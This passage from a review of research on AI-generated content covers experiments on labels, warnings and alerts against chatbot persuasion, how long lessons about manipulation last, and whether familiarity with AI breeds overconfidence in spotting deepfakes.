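Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that labels made content seem less accurate, but they too found limited effects beyond that.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared the two kinds of knowledge directly in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies.

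| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label had no meaningful effect, but revealing the aim and instructions halved the shift. This result doesn't depend on pooling, so it makes it more plausible that Orchinik and Rand's warning also reduced the shift by about half. However, these participants learned much more than a general warning would tell them. They saw the position the chatbot would defend, its method and its instruction to hide its goal, and any of these could have made them less receptive.

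People who were shown the chatbot's aim were more aware afterwards that someone had tried to persuade them, and they reported arguing back more. Both findings fit the theory, but the researchers asked about awareness and arguing back after measuring opinions, so the findings can't show that awareness caused the resistance.

The label may have failed because it gave people no new information, since 98% to 99% of participants in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. That can't explain why a label also made no difference for written messages in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues. Only 31% of the people who saw no label in that experiment thought AI had written the text, so the label was new information for many of those who saw it.

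People who believe a label on AI text already know what they would learn from a perfect detector, so learning to recognise AI writing would probably do little to protect them from an open argument for a policy. For practice generating AI content to protect them, it would have to teach them something about intent.

### When people resist too little or too much

Knowing that a chatbot is trying to persuade them doesn't always help people resist. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an e-book using a chatbot or an ordinary search page, and a random fifth of the books were "sponsored". Of those using the search page, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot told to promote the sponsored books. A warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels throughout the conversation reduced the chatbot figure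 only to 55.5%, which was not a significant drop.

People may have had little reason to resist, because the sponsored books were picked at random and were no worse than the others. A reader who likes the sound of a novel loses nothing by accepting a sponsored suggestion, whereas changing a political opinion under pressure may feel like more of a defeat.

Warnings can also make people resist the truth. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans who each held at least one economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to correct the misconceptions and was instructed to stay truthful. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources hostile to their own party. The strongest version of this message made the corrections 28% less effective. The share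 of people who gave up their misconception entirely fell from 34.4% to 22.1%.

These people stayed engaged in the conversation, writing more and arguing more. A warning is supposed to encourage that, but here they were arguing against the consensus of economists. Orchinik and Rand's neutral wording is less provocative than an accusation of party bias, so it may do less harm, but it needs to be tested with a chatbot that is right.

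### Persuasion without a warning

Orchinik and Rand's participants read the warning just before the conversation and gave their final opinions straight after it, so they had no time to forget the warning. They also knew which conversation the warning applied to, whereas a company that secretly wants its chatbot to influence people will not tell them when to be careful.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion of that kind. They built a chatbot service and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began to argue against some participants' views of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others kept an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation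 about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to about 21 percentage points on the same question.

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. When the subject did come up, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. In a separate test, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured social media, and opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations.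 So a hidden slant can work reasonably well when people are discussing the relevant subject.

The users' reactions complicate the theory of persuasion knowledge. People with the covert chatbot were only slightly more likely than others to say it was trying to persuade them (0.13 standard deviations). Those who had the open conversation were far more likely to say so (1.55 standard deviations), yet it moved them about ten times as much as the covert chatbot moved its users. Recognising an attempt to persuade evidently doesn't stop it from working, but may still weaken it, since nobody knows how far the same people would have moved if they had noticed nothing. A warning beforehand may also help more than noticing partway through, because people can then question the arguments from the start.

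The covert result is mildly reassuring for anyone deciding what to teach. This restrained form of hidden persuasion had little effect on people who had received no preparation, so even perfect training could have prevented only a small shift. A company using a more aggressive form might have a larger effect, although Velez and colleagues found that even their subtle version made people less willing to keep using the service.

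### Alerts during the conversation, and a little practice

Software could warn people when a company won't. In the trip-planning experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, the alerts came from AI Watchdog, a cartoon dog that sits beside the chat and barks when a separate AI model detects manipulation. The alerts cut the share of manipulative recommendations people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. One of those recommendations was for a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than its neighbour. Half the people without alerts chose it, compared with 13% of those who got them.

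The alerts worked without making people noticeably better at identifying manipulation. All participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and those who got the alerts flagged hardly more than those who got no help. Participants who had to write a reply to each alert followed 63.0% of the recommendations, which was not significantly different from the rate with no protection.

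The dog had to judge from the conversation alone, and it disagreed with the researchers' script on about one message in five, usually by barking when no manipulation was planned. Smith and colleagues avoided this problem by basing their labels on the chatbot's own plan. They also tried an automatic detector, but it barely agreed with human judges, so the 78% reduction from their labels is closer to what perfect alerts could achieve than to what people can install today.

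AI Watchdog's experiment also comes closest to directly comparing a warning with practice. Two groups read a briefing on five kinds of manipulation before they started, and one of them also had to draft a manipulative message. The group that only read the briefing followed 60.0% of the manipulative recommendations, and the group that also wrote a message followed 59.3%.

Drafting the message added almost nothing, but each group had only 30 people. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from a benefit of about 12 percentage points to a harm of about 10. Writing one example is also very little practice, and participants were asked to draft it themselves, not generate it with AI. None of the other experiments on warnings included a practice group, so the comparison between a 57-word warning and an afternoon of generating persuasive messages remains untested.

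## How long the resistance lasts

Researchers usually test people within minutes of a lesson. Someone who makes a deepfake in a school workshop may not see a convincing one until an election two years later. By then they may have forgotten what they learned, and the fakes may have changed.

### Five experiments over a month

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) provides much of the best evidence on forgetting. It reports five experiments with a total of 11,759 Americans, using a text, a game and a video as lessons. None of the lessons involved generative AI, but in the game, Bad News, players create and spread fake news.

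The text experiment, on climate change, had 1,825 participants. Some participants read a message about the scientific consensus and the misinformation that disputes it. They saw a misleading petition immediately afterward, or about 8 or 29 days later, suggesting that scientists disagree about the cause of global warming. Participants then estimated the percentage of climate scientists who have concluded that humans are causing it. The petition lowered the average estimate from 84.3% to 79.5% among people who had not read the message. Among people who had just read the message, the average rose from 84.7% to 92.1%.

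In the game experiment, 674 people rated how reliable they found misleading social media posts. The three video experiments used a 30-second video about emotional language, after which people rated how manipulative they found posts that came in manipulative and neutral versions. In the text and game experiments, some people also got a booster, meaning a repeat of the text or a five-minute version of the game. The effects, as Cohen's d, were these:

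| Lesson | Same day | 8 or 9 days later | 29 days later | 29 days later, with a booster after 8 or 9 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Bad News | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video (fifth experiment) | 0.30 | Not tested | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text's effect drops steeply and then levels off. On the first day, the average person who had read it did better than about 77% of the control group. After eight days the figure was 65%, and after 29 days it was 61%. The effect shrank by about half in the first eight days, but by only about a quarter of what remained over the next three weeks. If it had kept halving every eight days, the effect size (d) would have been about 0.06 by day 29. The estimates are imprecise (the interval for d at 29 days runs from 0.09 to 0.47), but part of the effect seems to last beyond the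 early forgetting.

People may have retained only one fact. The message described the scientific consensus and the test measured people's estimates of its size, so those who remembered that nearly all climate scientists agree could do well without having learned to resist manipulation. That would explain why estimates rose after the petition instead of holding steady. Specific corrections can last a long time, and van der Linden and colleagues cite a study in which debunking still had some effect up to two years later.

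The game's effect seems to fade fastest, but the evidence for a difference is weak. Its interval at nine days runs from −0.01 to 0.50, which includes the text's 0.38. Nearly half the participants due for the 29-day test dropped out, leaving an average of 135 people per group instead of the planned 220. The game also covers six techniques on any subject, whereas the text covers one claim, so the game's breadth could explain faster forgetting just as well as anything to do with producing content. Because the intervals overlap, the results are also consistent with Lewandowsky's view that format makes little difference.

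### Tests that work as boosters

Maertens had already led a set of experiments on Bad News, *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (2021). In one of them, with 151 people, players still rated fake news as less reliable three months after the game. In another, with 194 people, the effect was no longer significant after two months. The researchers had tested people at regular intervals in the three-month experiment but not in the two-month one. A further experiment, with 170 people, found that players weren't simply remembering their earlier answers.

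A test can act as a booster because recalling a lesson strengthens the memory of it. To rate a post, someone who has played Bad News has to recall the techniques from the game and check whether the post uses one. A control group that played Tetris takes the same tests but has no lesson to recall, so comparing the two groups doesn't remove this benefit. After several tests, the researchers are measuring the combined effect of the game and the practice, and someone who plays the game at home won't get that practice.

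In *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024) tested people two days after they watched an inoculation video. Those who had also taken a test right after the video were better than the control group at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones (d = 0.416). Those who had not taken the immediate test were no better than the control group (d = 0.010). A game produced much the same pattern, and the immediate test also improved people's memory of the lesson.

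In the text experiment, each person took only one test after the lesson, and the lesson's effect was still clear after eight days. Capewell and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they conclude that people must rehearse and apply a lesson for it to last. People may need less rehearsal to remember a single claim than to keep using a technique.

The evidence that the video's effect lasts has the same weakness. In the fifth experiment, everyone rated posts right after the first video, and the effect was still significant 29 days later. But Maertens and colleagues report that, without a booster, the video's effect lost significance within two weeks. They count the immediate test as a booster, so the abstract's statement that videos can work for a month depends on people having taken that test. The two-week results for Geissler's image lessons may overstate how long the effect lasts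 for the same reason, since everyone judged 15 images immediately after the lesson.

In their consensus statement, van der Linden and colleagues describe effects lasting three months or more when people get "brief reminders". This wording can obscure the fact that, at least in the three-month Bad News experiment, the reminders were the researchers' own tests.

In a follow-up of Bad Vaxx, Maertens, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2022, *Reports on Task WP2.2 (inoculation and diffusion)*) avoided the problem by testing each person only once, on a random day within a month of playing. Participants played the "good" version, in which players fight misinformation, and also did a short exercise with feedback. The effect on discernment was significant in the first ten days (0.76), but not in the next ten (about 0.28) or the last ten (0.31). People who played again after about ten days still showed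 a significant effect in the last ten days.

The shape of that decline is very uncertain. The study kept 3,805 people, but the reported statistics imply that the analysis of the first ten days used only about 50, and the interval for that estimate runs from 0.04 to 1.47. The later estimates don't keep falling, so they may have lost statistical significance partly because the groups were small.

### Memory, motivation and threat

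Reminding people of the danger should restore their resistance if it depends on the feeling of threat that McGuire emphasised. If it depends instead on remembering the lesson, they need to hear the content again.

The fifth experiment compared these possibilities in 2,220 people. Nine days after the original video, some watched it again. Others saw a video with emotional music and a warning about manipulation but no explanation of how it works, or one with the explanation but no music or warning. The rest saw an unrelated video. These were the results after 29 days, again as Cohen's d:

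| Second video | Memory, compared with no booster | Motivation, compared with no booster | Discernment, compared with people who never had the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (no booster) | – | – | 0.23 |
| Warning only | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.26 |
| Explanation only | 0.27 | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.44 |
| Original repeated | 0.33 | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.25 |

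The explanation worked best, which supports the idea that memory matters. But people who saw the original video again remembered the lesson at least as well as those who saw the explanation, yet were hardly better at spotting manipulation than people who had no booster. The memory questions covered details such as which example the video used. A second viewing may help people answer such questions without making them more likely to apply the lesson to a post.

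The warning didn't make people more motivated, so its results don't rule out a role for motivation. John Banas, who co-wrote the 2010 meta-analysis of inoculation research, peer-reviewed the paper. In the *Peer Review File*, he doubts that a warning alone would work, since motivated people still need some content to think about.

The text and game boosters also improved memory, but they did not increase motivation, and neither clearly restored resistance. People who reread the text showed a larger effect than those who read it once, but the difference was not significant (p = .085). The booster game had no significant effect on ratings at 29 days, although the paper's discussion lists it among the boosters that worked.

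Statistical models in the same paper link better memory with greater resistance. But people were not assigned to remember more, so the link could arise because attentive people both remember a lesson better and judge posts more carefully. Memory is better supported than threat as the explanation for lasting effects, but the evidence that restoring memory also restores resistance comes mainly from one 30-second video and its follow-up.

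Another reviewer objected to calling a month "long-term" and to comparing these lessons with vaccines, which often protect for years. The researchers replied that memory research counts anything beyond a few seconds as long-term, but they added a warning that psychological inoculation wears off faster than a vaccine. They also predicted that more than five boosters would make the effects last many months, but their experiments didn't test this.

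The objection also applies to Audrey Tang's vaccine comparison. If the effect of Tang's 2022 deepfake demonstration faded at anything like these rates, the demonstration alone would have given voters little protection in January 2024. Repeated campaigns could have reinforced the lesson, but then much of the protection would have come from the repetition.

### Defences people wrote and defences they read

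People might remember a lesson better if they produce something during it. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* suggests that the warnings and weakened doses of manipulation in Bad News could help players retain what they learn. McGuire's experiments partly test whether producing material helps, although his students wrote rebuttals rather than misinformation.

*Resistance to Persuasion* (Vinson, 1978) gives figures from the 1961 experiment by McGuire and Papageorgis, in which some students prepared a defence of a health belief two days before reading an attack on it. Students rated their agreement with the belief on a 15-point scale. They averaged 12.62 with no attack and 6.64 after an attack with no defence. Those who had read rebuttals of the attack's arguments averaged about 11.3 after the attack, and those who had written their own averaged about 9.3. Reading therefore prevented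 about 78% of the drop in agreement, and writing about 45%.

There was only one test, after two days, so these figures can't show whether the written defences faded sooner or were weaker from the start. The quality of the writing suggests they started out weaker. *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength* (Foster, 1968) reports that about half the students who wrote without an outline produced one argument or none, and that those who had an outline mostly reworded it.

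In another of McGuire's experiments, writing worked better than reading when the later attack used arguments the students hadn't prepared for, but reading still worked better against arguments they had prepared for. McGuire reasoned that students who had struggled to answer an argument would go looking for better answers. This is encouraging for hands-on lessons, because a manipulator is unlikely to stick to the examples from class, but the benefit depends on people continuing to think about the subject afterwards.

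A third experiment fits that explanation. Students who saw rebuttals of arguments other than those in the attack resisted it better after two days than immediately, perhaps because they had used the time to prepare. Maertens and colleagues found no sign of such a delay and think most of the loss happens early. But in their text experiment they tested no one between the first day and the eighth, so they would have missed a peak on the second day.

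Writing can also change the writer's mind. In a pilot study, Foster asked undergraduates to spend five minutes writing arguments against statements such as the advice to brush one's teeth after every meal. Their opinions moved towards what they had written, and a week later more of them had changed their opinions. Making propaganda is more like this task than like writing a rebuttal, so people who make a persuasive fake might also persuade themselves a little.

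The evidence that writing propaganda changes students' own opinions is weak. The pilot had no comparison group that skipped the writing, and opinions that start near the top of a scale can hardly move except down. Students with the strongest opinions changed most, which would also happen if their answers had drifted towards the middle. A lesson that has students write propaganda can reduce the risk of persuading them by having them rebut it afterwards.

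### When the cues stop working

A lesson can lose its value even when people remember it, because developers keep changing AI generators. Someone who remembers that AI images have merged fingers may still miss a fake because the latest generator draws hands correctly. The video experiments did not test for this, because Maertens and colleagues drew their posts from a single pool of 20, so the manipulation was as easy to recognise after a month as on the first day.

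Suppose a lesson covers ten flaws, a student remembers five of them after a month, and by then a new generator no longer produces six of the ten. If forgotten flaws are as likely as remembered ones to have disappeared, about two of the flaws she remembers will still help her. A booster that fully restored her memory would raise that to four, but she would need a new lesson to get beyond four.

An outdated cue can also do harm. Suppose a flaw appears in 60% of AI images and 10% of photographs, and a viewer calls an image fake whenever she sees it. Her sensitivity is

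d' = Z(0.60) − Z(0.10) = 0.25 + 1.28 ≈ 1.5

If a new generator produces the flaw in only 10% of its images, her d' falls to 0, but she still rejects 10% of photographs. If only 2% of the new images have the flaw, making it rarer than in real photographs, her d' is about −0.8 and she would do better by guessing. One of Russell's experts had this problem with o1-pro after treating slang as a sign of human writing.

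How well people detect fakes can depend heavily on the generator. In the 2026 test with pictures of damaged goods, people were nearly twice as likely to catch a fake from one generator as from another. But the two generators came from different companies, so this gap doesn't measure how quickly a detection skill goes out of date. Fakes from newer generators also aren't always harder to spot. Chen's participants did better with the visibly flawed StyleGAN3 faces than with the older StyleGAN2 ones.

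Teaching people to spot visible flaws seems to help less when fakes contain fewer of them. Geissler's written tips helped, but they were tested on images from 2024 or earlier. The Swiss lesson on high-quality deepfake videos had no direct effect even in the short term, so forgetting can't explain its failure. AI-generated text may be easier to detect, since most of Russell's experts who had never used Claude still recognised its articles as AI-written.

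To test whether people forget the lesson or the lesson goes out of date, researchers could teach one group a year before the test and another just before it, then show both groups and an untrained group images from old and new generators. If the group taught a year earlier did worse on the old images than the recently taught group, they would have forgotten some of the lesson. If the recently taught group did worse on the new images than on the old ones, and the untrained group did not, the lesson would be out of date.

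Lessons about manipulation may stay useful longer than lessons about visual flaws, because an invented expert or an appeal to fear works in much the same way whichever model wrote the post. The Bad News results suggest that people still forget such lessons, but a reminder is more likely to be enough to restore them.

### Continuing use as a booster

Using AI tools regularly might help people remember a lesson. It could also keep them familiar with current AI output as new versions come out, which a booster that repeats old material can't do.

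The booster experiments give some reason to doubt that ordinary use of AI would be enough to maintain resistance. People benefited when they had to apply the lesson to new posts or heard the explanation again. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email does neither. She checks whether the result says what she wants, without considering how she would recognise AI-written text in a stranger's message.

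More attentive use, such as editing AI text all day, might work better. But Russell's copyeditor used ChatGPT daily and was still unprepared for o1-pro, a model from the same company. Although this is only one person, it shows that regular use doesn't automatically keep someone's knowledge up to date.

Comparisons of frequent and infrequent users can't show whether continued use makes the effects of a lesson last longer. The Czech readers, for example, had not taken a lesson. The experiments by Maertens and colleagues can't show this either, because the researchers planned them in 2021 and January 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

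A direct test would give everyone the same lesson and then randomly assign some people to use an image generator every week and others to avoid such tools. A third group could take short quizzes with feedback, to show whether using the tools adds anything that practice at judging images does not. Each person would take only one test, a few months later, so that repeated testing didn't reinforce the lesson. The test would need genuine photographs as well as fakes from generators released before and after the lesson.

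Such a trial would have to be fairly large. In the text experiment, the repeat added about 0.19 standard deviations to the effect of a single reading. For an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of that size, the number of people needed in each group at the final test is about

n = 2 × (2.80 / 0.194)² ≈ 417

The researchers would have to recruit about 800 people per group if 48% dropped out, as in that experiment. Velez and colleagues kept thousands of voters on a chatbot service for eight weeks, so a trial of this size is feasible. Finding people willing to avoid image generators for several months may be harder, and the researchers would need to record what both groups actually used.

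## Whether familiarity with AI causes overconfidence

People can believe they have a detection skill that they have lost or never had. Russell's copyeditor kept relying on cues that had stopped working, because nobody pointed out the mistakes. Misplaced certainty can do harm whether people judge content to be real or AI-generated. A viewer who is sure that a video is real won't look up where it came from, and a teacher who is sure that a pupil's essay is AI-written may punish an innocent child. If making or using AI content increases people's confidence faster than their skill, it could leave them easier to deceive.

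### Measuring overconfidence

Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy. Suppose a woman judges 20 videos, is 80% sure of each answer on average, and gets 13 right:

overconfidence = 80% − 65% = 15 percentage points

A negative result would mean she was underconfident. A result of zero would not necessarily mean she was well calibrated, because she could be 65% sure on average and right 65% of the time, yet surest about the answers she got wrong. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, defines perfect calibration more strictly, so that people who report 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

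Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, measured overconfidence in three ways. In November 2025, 973 American adults each watched 18 short, silent videos, half filmed and half generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Before starting, they predicted how many they would get right and where they would rank among 100 American adults. They also rated how sure they were of each answer.

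On average, people expected to get 61.9% right and got 62.5%. Their average certainty was 63.7%, so the group was barely overconfident about its own performance. They ranked themselves at about the 63rd percentile on average, 12.8 points above the true average of 50. Some of that gap could be justified, because the researchers asked them to compare themselves with American adults but ranked them against the other participants. People who sign up for online studies may well be better at this task than the average adult.

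### Why low scorers look overconfident

The averages don't show that low scorers overestimated their results while high scorers underestimated theirs. The lowest-scoring quarter expected to get 58.8% right and got 44.9%, while the highest-scoring group expected 64.4% and got 81.9%. Psychologists call this pattern the Dunning–Kruger effect. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) recounts that Kruger and Dunning thought people of low ability are also bad at judging themselves.

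Luck can produce the same pattern. If everyone in the video test had the same 62.5% chance of getting each video right, and knew it, about one person in five would still get nine or fewer of the 18 videos right through bad luck. Those people would look overconfident even though they had judged their own ability correctly.

| Videos right out of 18 | Real participants: expected | Real participants: actual | Identical people: expected | Identical people: actual |
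|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or fewer | 58.8% | 44.9% | 62.5% | 45.9% |
| 14 or more | 64.4% | 81.9% | 62.5% | 80.6% |

This is regression to the mean. People with extreme scores have usually had some good or bad luck, and would score closer to the average if they took the test again. The real participants' scores were more spread out than luck alone would make them, so they did differ in ability, but by a rough calculation luck accounts for about two thirds of the variation. The lowest-scoring quarter would then get about 57% right on a new set of videos, close to what they had predicted. Their average certainty while judging was 62.1%, so perhaps five points of overconfidence remain.

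*Skill and self-knowledge* traces the problem to researchers using one score both to sort people by skill and to calculate how wrong they were about themselves. The partial remedy it describes is to sort people using a separate set of questions, which removes the effect of luck in the score but not the effect of noise in people's estimates of themselves. Xue and colleagues could do this with their existing data by sorting people on nine videos and measuring overconfidence on the other nine. Better analysis may even reverse the pattern. The University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head* describes a reanalysis of large datasets in which more able people tended to be the most overconfident.

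### Whether AI users were more overconfident

Comparing people by how often they use AI avoids this problem, since frequent users are no more likely than others to have bad luck on a test. Xue and colleagues asked how often people used ten AI tools, including ChatGPT, Midjourney, Sora and the video generator Runway. This measure is closer to hands-on experience than most measures of familiarity, because many of the tools make images or video. But the average was only 1.43 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), so most people had used few or none of the tools.

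More frequent users were more overconfident on all three measures, after adjustment for age, education, self-rated AI literacy and several other factors. For each standard deviation of extra use, people's overestimate of their score was about 3.5 percentage points larger, their excess certainty in their answers about 3 points larger, and their overestimate of their rank about 3.6 percentile points larger. These links are small, and overconfidence was more strongly linked to age than to AI use.

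They don't mean that using AI made people worse at the task. In a comparison without those adjustments, people who used AI more than the median participant were better at telling the videos apart, but they rated their own ability higher still.

AI literacy was linked much more strongly than AI use to overconfidence about the score (0.48 standard deviations, compared with 0.16), but this is close to circular. The three literacy questions asked people to rate their own ability to recognise AI, such as whether they could tell if they were interacting with an AI or a "real human". Anyone who overrates this ability will get a high literacy score and also predict too many correct answers.

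The link with AI use is harder to dismiss because it remained after adjustment for those answers, but it can't establish that using the tools causes overconfidence. Confident people may be more eager to try new tools, and some people choose high numbers on every questionnaire.

In the study, people who were too certain of their answers were also more willing to send the videos to family or friends. Each extra standard deviation of excess certainty was associated with willingness 0.33 points higher on a seven-point scale, where the average was 2.44. When the researchers considered all three measures of overconfidence together, predicting too high a score or ranking oneself too high had no clear link with willingness to share.

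Overconfident viewers were more willing to share a video they took for real footage and less willing to share one they took for AI. This would make them more likely to pass on a convincing fake. But the measure of overconfidence subtracts accuracy from certainty, so certainty alone, justified or not, could explain the link with sharing.

Use of AI tools was more strongly linked to sharing than excess certainty was (0.59 points per standard deviation). Frequent users may simply enjoy such videos, and respondents weren't asked whether they would present them as real.

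### Reasoning with ChatGPT

The best-known evidence for the worry that familiarity with AI causes overconfidence comes from a task that involved neither detection nor deception. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), later published as *AI Makes You Smarter But None the Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had people solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with help from ChatGPT, then estimate how many they had got right.

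People who claimed more technical understanding of AI tended to overestimate their scores more. The correlation was about 0.2 in both of the paper's studies, so technical understanding accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Practical use of AI, which is closer to hands-on experience, was not significantly correlated with overestimation in either study (0.05 and 0.09). All these measures were self-ratings, so a general tendency to rate oneself highly could explain the correlations, as it could in the video study.

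The second study offers some further support for the worry. People who rated themselves higher on technical understanding or practical use were slightly worse at telling which of their answers were right (correlations of −0.21 and −0.15). Neither correlation was significant in the first study.

Using ChatGPT during the test did not itself make people more overconfident. The first study had no group of its own working without AI, but the second did, and that group overestimated its score by just as much:

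| Group | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second study, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

The second study's comparison doesn't support Koch's claim, made in a review of this research, that the gap between people's performance and their opinion of it widens with AI. Koch's explanation for the supposed widening is that AI lets people produce work far beyond their own ability, and they then judge themselves by that work. This is still worth testing on people who make fakes, because someone who makes a flawless portrait in a minute might feel like an expert on AI portraits, although the generator did nearly everything.

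### Confidence after the image lessons

Lessons can raise confidence without raising skill. After the test in the main image study, Geissler and colleagues asked people how confident they were that they could tell real images from fake ones, on a scale from 0 (not confident at all) to 100 (very confident). The table shows their answers and the share of all 15 images they got right, calculated from the separate results for AI images and photographs.

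| Lesson | Confidence (0 to 100) | Images judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 | 68.9% |
| Written tips | 72.8 | 73.5% |
| Tips with examples | 72.4 | 76.2% |
| Game | 68.2 | 70.9% |
| Explanation of image generation | 67.8 | 71.0% |
| Practice with feedback | 74.2 | 68.1% |

The people who had practised with feedback were the most confident and the least accurate. If the confidence ratings are read as percentages, this group was about 6 points overconfident, while every other group was close to calibrated or slightly underconfident. But people who say they are "very confident" may not expect to be right 100% of the time, so the comparison between groups is more reliable than the gap between confidence and accuracy within a group.

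Even that comparison is uncertain, because the 6-point difference in confidence between the practice group and people without a lesson was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .092). According to the paper's text, the lesson that raised confidence without improving accuracy was the explanation of image generation, but in the paper's table that group was slightly less confident than people without a lesson. Individuals' confidence was also only weakly correlated with their accuracy (0.12 for AI images and 0.16 for photographs).

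If the rise was real, it may have happened because the practice images were easy. The researchers had chosen the AI images to illustrate obvious errors, such as a saucer floating beneath a cup. People who got most of these right would have had good reason to feel confident, and they couldn't have known that the test would be harder.

### Feedback that corrects people

Feedback worked better for the Czech readers in the experiment by Milička and colleagues. The researchers told one randomly assigned group after every pair which text was human, while the other group found out their results only at the end. The first group was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the second. The first group's odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair, whereas the second group didn't improve.

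Feedback left average confidence almost unchanged (4.2 out of 7 with feedback and 4.3 without), but it changed which answers people were confident about. Without feedback, each step up the confidence scale multiplied the odds of being right by 0.87 (95% interval 0.79 to 0.96), so people were less accurate when they were more confident. At the top of the scale, they were wrong more often than right. With feedback, each step multiplied the odds by 1.09 (0.99 to 1.21).

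Milička and colleagues describe the people who got feedback as justifiably confident, which is slightly too generous because the second interval is consistent with no relationship. But the groups differ by about 3.2 standard errors, so feedback very probably stopped people from being surest when they were wrong.

A mistaken rule explains some of the confident errors. People tended to assume that the more readable text in a pair was the human one, but they found the AI text more readable in about 70% of pairs. People who got no feedback could keep applying this rule without discovering that it was wrong. A few of them were almost consistently wrong, which didn't happen in the group that got feedback. That group still relied on readability, but much less.

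The Czech readers also got feedback throughout the test, and the pairs were drawn at random from the same collection, so the early ones were no easier than the later ones. Geissler's participants had practised on only five AI images, each chosen to illustrate an error, so they could not learn from the practice how well they would do on subtler fakes.

Feedback can also lower people's confidence in their ability while improving their performance. In *Inability to detect deepfakes*, 48 people trained with feedback and improved their accuracy by around 20%, while 48 people without feedback did not improve. Compared with that group, the people given feedback lost belief in their ability to do the task (self-efficacy). They also became more anxious about the misuse of AI and reported more negative feelings.

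This is strong evidence against the idea that learning about deepfakes always breeds overconfidence. People who had greatly overrated their ability would have become better calibrated, but those who had judged it about right could now be underconfident. The distress may also lead people to stop trusting genuine videos or give up on judging videos at all.

Feedback may help even when it doesn't make people more skilled. Xue and colleagues cite earlier research in which telling people how they had performed lowered their confidence without improving their accuracy. That still improves calibration for someone who had been overconfident. The Croatian pupils, by contrast, weren't told how many genuine photographs they were now rejecting, and they became more confident.

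### What people find out by making fakes

Experience can correct overconfidence only if people judge items without knowing their source, commit to an answer, and then learn whether they were right. Some of the items also have to be genuine, or people won't learn how often they mistake genuine content for AI-generated content.

Generating an image does none of this, because the maker knows its origin from the start. The feedback they get is about the picture. If a hand has six fingers, they can change the prompt and try again. Xue and colleagues also cite research by Sanchez and Dunning in which beginners became more overconfident after their first experiences of learning a task, roughly the stage a single workshop reaches.

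Showing a fake to friends tests their ability to detect it, not the maker's. If it fools six out of ten, the maker learns something about how easily people are fooled, but might naturally but mistakenly conclude that they would have done better themselves.

People who edit AI text for a living also can't tell from their work alone how good they are at detecting it. People scrolling through social media do constantly judge items of unknown origin, but they seldom learn whether they were right, and they are least likely to look up the fakes that fool them completely.

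A class could add the missing test to a lesson in making fakes. Pupils would generate images, mix them with genuine photographs of the same subjects, and swap sets with another group. Each pupil would mark every image as real or fake and record how sure they were as a percentage, then see the correct answers and subtract their accuracy from their average confidence. The test would have to include the most convincing fakes as well as the funny ones, or it might encourage the false confidence it is meant to correct.
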